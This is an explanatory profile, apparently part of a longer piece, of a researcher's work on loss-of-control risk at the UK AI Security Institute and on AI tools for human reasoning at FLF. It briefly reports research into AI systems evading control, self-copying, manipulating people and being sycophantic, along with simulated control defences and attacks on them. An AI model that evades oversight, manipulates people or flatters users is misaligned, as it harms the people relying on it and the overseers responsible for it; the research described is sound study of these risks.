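Sourbut lists his post at the institute as Autonomous Systems. According to MATS's biography of Alan Cooney, who leads that workstream, the team assesses the capabilities and risks of advanced systems from companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. MATS describes Sourbut's work as modelling and evaluating the risk of loss of control. Risk modelling generally means working out how a harm could happen and how likely it is, and evaluation means testing whether a system has the abilities that the harm would require.

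Several of the AI Security Institute's current research questions resemble those in Sourbut's essay. In its work on autonomy, the institute studies how well AI systems can do their own AI research, copy themselves, manipulate people and otherwise evade control. A separate programme on societal resilience covers the adoption of AI across critical sectors, where dependence would arise. No public source connects these programmes with his essay, and other researchers had raised the same concerns, so the resemblance is not evidence of his influence.

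The institute's departing chief scientist writes in *Reflections on AISI* (2026) that there is wide disagreement about whether loss of control is a plausible threat and what form it would take. The institute can try to break safeguards that already exist against known dangers. But when it began research on controlling AI systems that might not be trustworthy, no developer had safeguards against such systems in place, so its staff had to simulate defences and then attack them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since introduced their own monitoring.

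The British government has nevertheless come to treat the subject as more than speculation. In an October 2025 speech quoted by the House of Lords Library, Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, spoke of future risks from autonomous systems that "may evade human oversight and control", though he said he was not forecasting Hollywood scenarios. A parliamentary question soon repeated his phrase almost word for word. In the reply of 17 December, which appears in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the minister Kanishka Narayan said that many experts took possible loss of control seriously and that the institute's role was to build the evidence.

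No public source gives the dates of Sourbut's time at the institute. He started no earlier than late 2023, when the institute was created, and had probably left by 19 May 2025, when he and others announced a fellowship at FLF. There is also no public account of his day-to-day work. Some of that omission is deliberate, since the AI Security Institute says it cannot publish the full scope of its methods and aims because the work is sensitive.

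He has continued to advise governments since leaving. MATS says he remains in contact on AI governance with the FCDO, DSIT, members of Parliament and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that compares and coordinates their policies. MATS does not say what advice he gives. He has argued publicly that some preparations cannot wait for better AI to help, because they take a long time however clever the planners are. His examples are monitoring and defence against biological threats, and building political coalitions.

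## AI tools for human reasoning at the Future of Life Foundation

Sourbut told the officials that people may notice a danger too late or fail to agree on what to do about it. At the Future of Life Foundation (FLF), he works on tools that might help with both problems. FLF helps new projects get started and is separate from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works to reduce catastrophic risks from powerful technologies. FLI mainly makes grants, runs educational outreach and lobbies the United Nations, the US government and the European Union.

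Sourbut's job at FLF is to find and develop ambitious ideas. MATS lists his priorities as raising people's collective intelligence, defensive technology, and "gentle and manageable multiagent transitions". The last of these resembles his work on delegation games, which also concerned many machines acting at once. He has also returned to MATS as a mentor, and his profile there covers tests for dangerous capabilities, computing hardware, governance and forecasting.

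### The 2025 fellowship

In May 2025, Sourbut helped to announce a twelve-week programme, running from 14 July to 3 October, for people to start building AI tools for reasoning and coordination. The Future of Life Foundation's *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* offered a stipend of $25,000 to $50,000, expert advice and a shared office in the San Francisco Bay Area. In a job posting, *AI for Human Reasoning Fellowship*, the foundation invited professionals, entrepreneurs and people early in their careers to apply from anywhere in the world.

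FLF described the scheme as something between a research fellowship and a startup incubator. Fellows would explore possible uses of AI, then draw up plans and build prototypes. At the end they would present their work to potential funders, including FLF, which also offered to help some fellows start organisations.

FLF argued that leaders facing rapid change may misunderstand their situation, or understand it and still fail to act together. It thought that better tools would help whether AI advanced gradually or suddenly, and that they might also slow down races between rivals and stop small, well-organised groups from exploiting everyone else. The announcement described the fellowship as potentially "decisive in averting existential risk", a strong claim for a twelve-week programme to build prototypes. FLF made a good case that clearer thinking would be useful in many futures, but it didn't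 show that the people making the critical decisions would use the tools. Clearer thinking also would not end every race. In the prisoner's dilemma that Sourbut used in his delegation paper, both players understand the situation perfectly and still do badly, so it matters that FLF also asked for coordination tools.

### The design sketches

In December 2025 Sourbut and researchers at Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, began publishing descriptions of tools they thought near-term AI could make possible. They hoped concrete designs would encourage others to build the tools. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) covers collective epistemics, which is how a community shares information and works out what to trust.

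Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) describes the rest of the series, which goes beyond public information. For personal decisions, Sourbut and his co-authors imagine assistants that prepare briefings, coach people through difficult situations, and warn them before they do something they may regret. Tools for strategic awareness would make quick forecasts, explore a plan's likely results, and gather intelligence from open sources. For coordination, AI systems would help groups find points of agreement, negotiate for each party using confidential information, and introduce people who have reason to work together.

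### Following one claim through five tools

The first of Forethought's designs, "community notes for everything", would place a small card beside a misleading sentence online. In an example much like Forethought's own, an article blames a data centre for a town's water crisis when farming has contaminated the supply. The card would give the real cause and link to the evidence.

The social network X already has such notes. Users write them, and X shows a note only if a large share of readers across the political spectrum find it helpful. Tang and Baxter (2026) discuss a post about Iran which said that the USS Lincoln had been damaged and there were casualties. The post's picture was AI-generated, and the note explained in detail what was wrong with it. Baxter thinks this detail is a big reason people on both sides trust the notes more than generic misinformation warnings.

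Volunteers can't annotate the whole internet, and a false post may spread widely before they finish a note. Sourbut and his co-authors would therefore have AI systems write the notes and have other models predict whether readers with different views would approve of them. A note could then appear immediately, and readers' ratings would later confirm or correct the prediction. *Will We Get Wise Enough Fast Enough?*, a post by Elicit, which makes AI research tools, suggests automating the voting as well as the writing. That would allow a note on every post, but the notes' authority comes from agreement between people who usually disagree, and a prediction of their agreement is only as reliable as the ratings that test it. Even with human voters, a correct note about a divisive subject may never appear if one side refuses to call it helpful.

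Cost is a smaller problem. Forethought guesses that checking a short post and writing a note takes about 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and costs one to ten cents. If 10,000 people read the post, that is at most a thousandth of a cent per reader.

An article can also mislead without containing a false sentence. It might accurately report that tap water turned foul in the year the data centre opened, and leave readers to draw the wrong conclusion. Rhetoric highlighting is meant to catch this. The software would separate a text into its stated and implied claims, retrieve the works it cites, and look for loaded language, selective quotation and similar faults. It would then underline only the serious faults, with a one-line explanation for each. Writers could run the same check on their own drafts.

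This is much more expensive. Forethought assumes that a person reads 600 sentences an hour and that each sentence needs five model calls of 1,000 tokens, which adds up to three million tokens an hour. At the prices used in the community notes estimate, that would cost $30 to $300, though cheaper models could reduce it to about a dollar. The obvious solution is to analyse each article once for all its readers. If a thousand people shared the $30 to $300 cost, each would pay 3 to 30 cents.

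Reliability tracking would assess the author rather than the article. Sourbut and his co-authors point out that a pundit whose bold prediction fails can currently just make another one. The software would collect a person's public statements, sort them into factual claims, predictions and promises, and compare them with primary sources or with what happened later. A reader might learn that the commentator blaming the data centre is usually right about local politics but wrong about water.

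Scoring people is hard because many statements are vague and some disputes have no agreed answer. Sourbut and his co-authors propose handling vague statements by averaging over their plausible meanings. Since people might protect their scores by saying only dull things or deleting old posts, the software would also track who makes interesting claims and who deletes old posts. For controversial subjects, they suggest letting users choose which sources to trust. They don't discuss the drawback that if a politician's supporters and opponents check the same statements against different sources, the politician can mislead the supporters and keep a perfect record with them.

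Readers may also distrust whoever makes the ratings. Unreliable speakers have good reason to encourage that distrust, and might even set up rival ratings. Sourbut and his co-authors answer that the method, and perhaps each judgement, must be open to audit. Critics could then expose a biased rating, although most readers would still have to decide which critics to believe.

### Testing the machines that do the judging

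Someone who doubts the article about the water might ask a chatbot instead, but the chatbot's developer may own the data centre. Tests of epistemic virtue would be meant to show whether the reader can rely on the chatbot's answer in such a case. In a "flip test", the examiner asks the same question about the developer's data centre and a competitor's, and looks for a difference in the answers. A similar test varies the opinion the user seems to hold, to detect sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear.

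Other tests would measure calibration, which is whether claims that a model calls 70 per cent likely turn out true about 70 per cent of the time. Sourbut and his co-authors suggest proper scoring rules, which give a model its best expected score when it states the probability it actually assigns. One common rule, the Brier score, sets the penalty as the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false). A model that assigns a claim a 70 per cent probability can expect a penalty of 0.21 if it states 70 per cent and 0.30 if it states 100 per cent.

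They also propose a "pedantic mode", in which a model avoids any statement that a careful reader could interpret as a false claim. To test this mode, software would list every claim that such a reader might attribute to the model and check each one against sources. Published rankings would inform journalists and other users, and developers could use the same tests to improve their models. Because developers might learn to pass a fixed test without making their models more trustworthy, Sourbut and his co-authors recommend changing the methods from time to time.

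Language models would do much of the judging in all these tools, so any bias in the models matters. Researchers have found that language models used as judges tend to favour their own writing. A judge with this preference might rank a machine-written note above a clearer one by a local hydrologist. Flip tests that swap the names of companies or ideologies would not reveal this preference if the model is responding to writing style. Testers would need to compare the model's choices with those of people who don't know which text came from a machine.

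### Tracing a claim to its source

Provenance tracing would connect these assessments to the underlying evidence. A reader who tapped on the claim about the data centre could see that the article relied on a campaign leaflet, which relied on a newspaper story, which relied on an earlier version of the leaflet. The software would detect the circle and give the claim little weight. It might also find a laboratory report that identified fertiliser in the water, which none of these sources had cited.

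Forethought sees no obvious technical barrier to building this now but warns that errors could accumulate. If a model judges each link correctly 95 per cent of the time and its mistakes are independent, it gets all the links in a chain of ten right only about 60 per cent of the time. The system is also hard to start because it is most useful once it covers a lot of material. Sourbut and his co-authors would begin with parts that are useful on their own, such as a button that checks whether a cited paper supports the sentence citing it.

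### When honesty would pay

Sourbut and his co-authors expect the tools to help individual readers, but they expect most of the benefit to come from changes in what people choose to say. They compare honesty with corruption, which can be normal in one society and rare in another. A lie stands out where most public statements are honest, so somebody investigates it and the liar suffers, but where lying is common nobody bothers to investigate and liars benefit. Each condition tends to sustain itself, though a technology that makes lies easy to detect could move a society from dishonesty to honesty. They think an honest society would be better at noticing catastrophic risks and would make it harder for anyone to gain power by manipulating people.

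A little arithmetic, which the sketch does not include, makes the conditions clearer. Let g be what a speaker gains from a lie and c what a warning label costs them. If the tool labels lies with probability p and honest statements, by mistake, with probability q, lying pays when

g > (p − q) × c.

If a lie gains the speaker 10 and being labelled a liar carries a penalty of 50, a tool that catches a tenth of lies and makes no mistakes imposes an average penalty of 5 per lie, so lying is still worthwhile. If it catches 40 per cent, the average penalty rises to 20 and honesty is the better choice. But if the tool also labels a quarter of honest statements as lies, lying adds only 7.5 to the average penalty a speaker already faces, and is worthwhile again. Avoiding false labels on honest statements therefore matters as much as catching lies.

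The tools have less influence over c, the amount a speaker loses when a lie is labelled. In a society where lies are unremarkable, a speaker might lose only 8, and then even perfect detection would not deter a lie worth 10. Better detection could change people's expectations over time, which is the hope expressed in the sketch, but only if people first care about the labels.

Weak demand is therefore the most serious doubt about the project. Sourbut and his co-authors accept that the tools are most valuable when they reach many people and that most people won't look for them. *AI for Cultural Enlightenment* adds that the problem is partly circular, because people already need fairly good standards of reasoning to see that a tool would improve theirs.

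One way around this is to build the tools into social networks and browsers that people already use. Another is to serve experts. Sourbut and his co-authors note in the sketch that almost nobody looks at weather satellite data, yet many people get better forecasts because of it. They also wonder whether people might buy protection from manipulation as they buy antivirus software. The satellite comparison works well for journalists checking facts, but readers who distrust journalists may benefit less. A platform that profits from outrage may also not want a tool that highlights it.

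### A shared store of evidence

If every tool had to investigate the water supply from scratch, much of the work would be wasted. Sourbut and Ben Goldhaber, a colleague at FLF, described a possible solution in *A Knowledge Commons for the 21st Century*, which they published in a personal capacity. Goldhaber joked that the Britishisms showed Sourbut had written most of it. The paper proposes a shared infrastructure that records where claims come from and how people have argued about them.

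The proposal has several layers. The bottom layer holds observations and documents, such as the laboratory report in the water example, with information about who produced them and when. Above it, an inference layer records which evidence supports which claim, so that anyone can follow the reasoning from the fertiliser in the sample to the farms upstream. A discourse layer adds objections and rival explanations. A critic might argue that the data centre had used so much water that the pollution became more concentrated.

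Goldhaber and Sourbut want to leave judgements about whom to believe to the top layer, the applications that draw on the store. They think earlier systems failed to spread partly because those systems imposed rigid rules or explicit probabilities on people who reason in different ways. People who will never agree about the data centre may still agree on what each side has argued and where its case is weakest. The store would record an attempt to smear an argument as another entry.

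No single organisation would have to run the store, which is part of their answer to distrust. Institutions like public libraries might each look after a subject, or anyone might contribute and endorse material. Either arrangement would have to deal with people who omit or misrepresent sources. Goldhaber and Sourbut expect checking, sometimes by adversaries, to limit invented sources, and write that "the epistemic power is in the process, not in the AI". They also concede that editorial bias can return whenever someone summarises the record, which is a serious weakness because most people will read only a summary.

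Sourbut and Goldhaber expect few people to trace a claim themselves. They argue that it would be enough for everyone to know that they could, and that other people's AI assistants, which are "far less lazy", would. This would put pressure on writers, but it also raises the worry that people will lose the ability to check things for themselves. Sourbut discussed this worry in the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *How AI Can Help Humanity Reason Better (with Oly Sourbut)* (20 January 2026), which has a chapter on "human use and atrophy". In the essay, he and Goldhaber insist that people remain central, and borrow Audrey Tang's idea of putting machines in the human loop. Language models would do the clerical work, and humans would supply judgement from time to time.

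Whether such tools preserve people's skills depends on what they show their users. The design sketches include classroom tools that point out and explain rhetorical tricks, which gives students practice in recognising them that a reliability score alone would not. Sourbut's earlier warning about dependence also applies, because people who had forgotten how to check claims would find it hard to give up a checking tool that had gone wrong.

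Goldhaber and Sourbut say they have a long list of overambitious projects of this kind that achieved very little, and they think distribution and uptake are plausibly the biggest challenge. They still thought the idea could begin to gain traction in 2026, because language models had made the clerical work much easier. One person could now save an investigation in a common format for everyone else to reuse.

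### How much time the tools have

Tools that depend on wide adoption need time, and how much they will get depends on how fast AI improves. In an undated forum comment, Sourbut wrote that there is a good chance that a meaningful intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates without growth in computing power, is difficult or impossible until AI has roughly human sample-efficiency, meaning that it learns about as much as a person does from the same number of examples. He reasons that research depends on taste, a sense of which problems and experiments are worth pursuing, and that researchers must keep relearning it as their field changes, often from few examples. *AI 2027* (April 2025), a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes much faster progress. In it, AI systems first speed up research at a fictional leading company, and in 2027 they surpass the best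 human AI researchers. The two views are compatible, because Sourbut's condition concerns progress without additional computing power, and AI companies are still adding it. But an AI that replaced the best researchers would presumably need their taste, so its arrival in 2027 would mean either that AI had become far more sample-efficient or that it could acquire taste in some other way. It would also leave only about a year for people to adopt FLF's tools.
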